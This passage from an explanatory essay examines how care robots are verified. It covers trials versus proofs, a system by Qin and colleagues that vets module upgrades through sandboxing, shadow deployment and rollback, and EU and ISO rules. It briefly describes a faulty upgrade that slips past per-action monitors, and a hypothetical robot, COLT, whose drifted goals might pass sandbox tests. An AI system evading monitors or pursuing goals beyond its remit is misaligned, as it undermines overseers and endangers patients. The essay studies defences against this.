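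The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble what the robot will meet in use. An impostor trying to get into a resident's room will pick a story he thinks will work, so trials with ordinary visitors can't put a bound on his chance of success, however many are run.

Trials have one advantage over proofs, which is that a nurse who watches the robot at 300 doors can judge whether it behaved decently, including in ways that nobody wrote down. Her judgement is weak evidence about rare events, but it is evidence about conduct. It is also sensible to use trials for what can't be checked any other way. If a small verified controller caps the grip force, for example, the care home doesn't need three million handshakes to trust the cap.

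### When a module changes after approval

An update affects these kinds of evidence differently. The seL4 proof covers any program that runs on the kernel, so it still holds if all of those programs change. Developers have to rerun a model check if the rules change. If they retrain a policy, the count of clean trials, strictly speaking, goes back to zero.

Because COLT arrived as an upgrade, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wanted the substrate to certify every change to a robot's modules. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, built a system that vets upgrades for a simulated robot arm. In their example of what it should catch, a new grasping module succeeds more often than the old one but grips 40% harder and skips a check of the gripper's alignment. Every grasp stays below the force limit, so a monitor that checks each action separately finds nothing wrong.

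Their system therefore compares each new version with the one it would replace:

1. It checks whether other programs can still call the module, whether the module asks for new permissions, whether its behaviour has shifted, and whether the robot can still recover if it fails.
2. It runs the module in a sandbox, isolated from the real task.
3. In a stage called shadow deployment, the new version receives the same live data as the old one, while only the old one controls the robot.
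4. If the results clear set thresholds, it activates the new version and continues to monitor it. If the behaviour drifts, it rolls back to the old version.

In a screening test with 18 good upgrades and 24 deliberately faulty ones, the system accepted all the good ones and blocked 18 of the faulty ones. Qin and colleagues report that later stages caught the other six, which were borderline. Shadow deployment found 40% of the regressions detected in the two testing stages, and the sandbox alone would have missed these.

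A longer test ran through six rounds of upgrades, 15 times over. These are the averages for the final round:

| | Never upgrade | Upgrade at once | Upgrade after checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The gain in safety is large and statistically solid. Upgrading immediately gained 7.4 percentage points over never upgrading, while upgrading after checks gained 1.9, about a quarter as much. These figures don't support Qin and colleagues' conclusion that their method preserves most of the benefit of upgrading. The results varied a lot between runs, so the true share could be quite different.

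When the researchers disturbed the sensors, the motors or the positions of objects after an upgrade, rollback restored safe operation in 79.6% of attempts. Because about one attempt in five failed, a robot shouldn't be supporting a patient when it attempts a rollback.

This certification also differs from the one Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had in mind, because it compares a module with its predecessor, whereas their joint check combines the goals of all the modules. COLT might have passed it, since COLT needed no new permission to care about its patient's daughter and might have done very well in sandbox tests with sad patients. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is also difficult to apply to robots that run on a single end-to-end policy, which has no separate modules to compare.

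### What the law asks for

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, addresses part of this problem. It replaces the older directive in January 2027. Under the regulation, manufacturers can't certify their own safety components if the components' behaviour evolves through machine learning. An independent body has to assess these before sale. It is less clear how far this requirement applies to a network that the manufacturer trained once and then froze.

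The regulation also covers changes after the sale. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine's learning nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard. The machine must keep records of its safety-related decisions for a year and a log of safety-software versions for five years after each upload. Anyone who later modifies a machine, even just its software, can take on the manufacturer's duties if the manufacturer did not plan for the change and it makes the machine significantly more dangerous.

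These provisions would apply to a cap on grip force. They protect health and safety, and in some cases property and the environment, but have no rule about consent to enter a room. Their closest requirement is to limit the psychological stress of working alongside a machine. The main international robot standards, ISO 10218 for industrial robots (revised in 2025) and ISO 13482 for personal care robots, are also safety standards.

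The 2016 British standard BS 8611 covers ethics, but according to Charisi and colleagues, it identifies issues designers should consider without prescribing what the ethical requirements should be. An inspector can use it to ask whether a manufacturer thought about privacy, but not to determine how long the robot should wait outside room 12.
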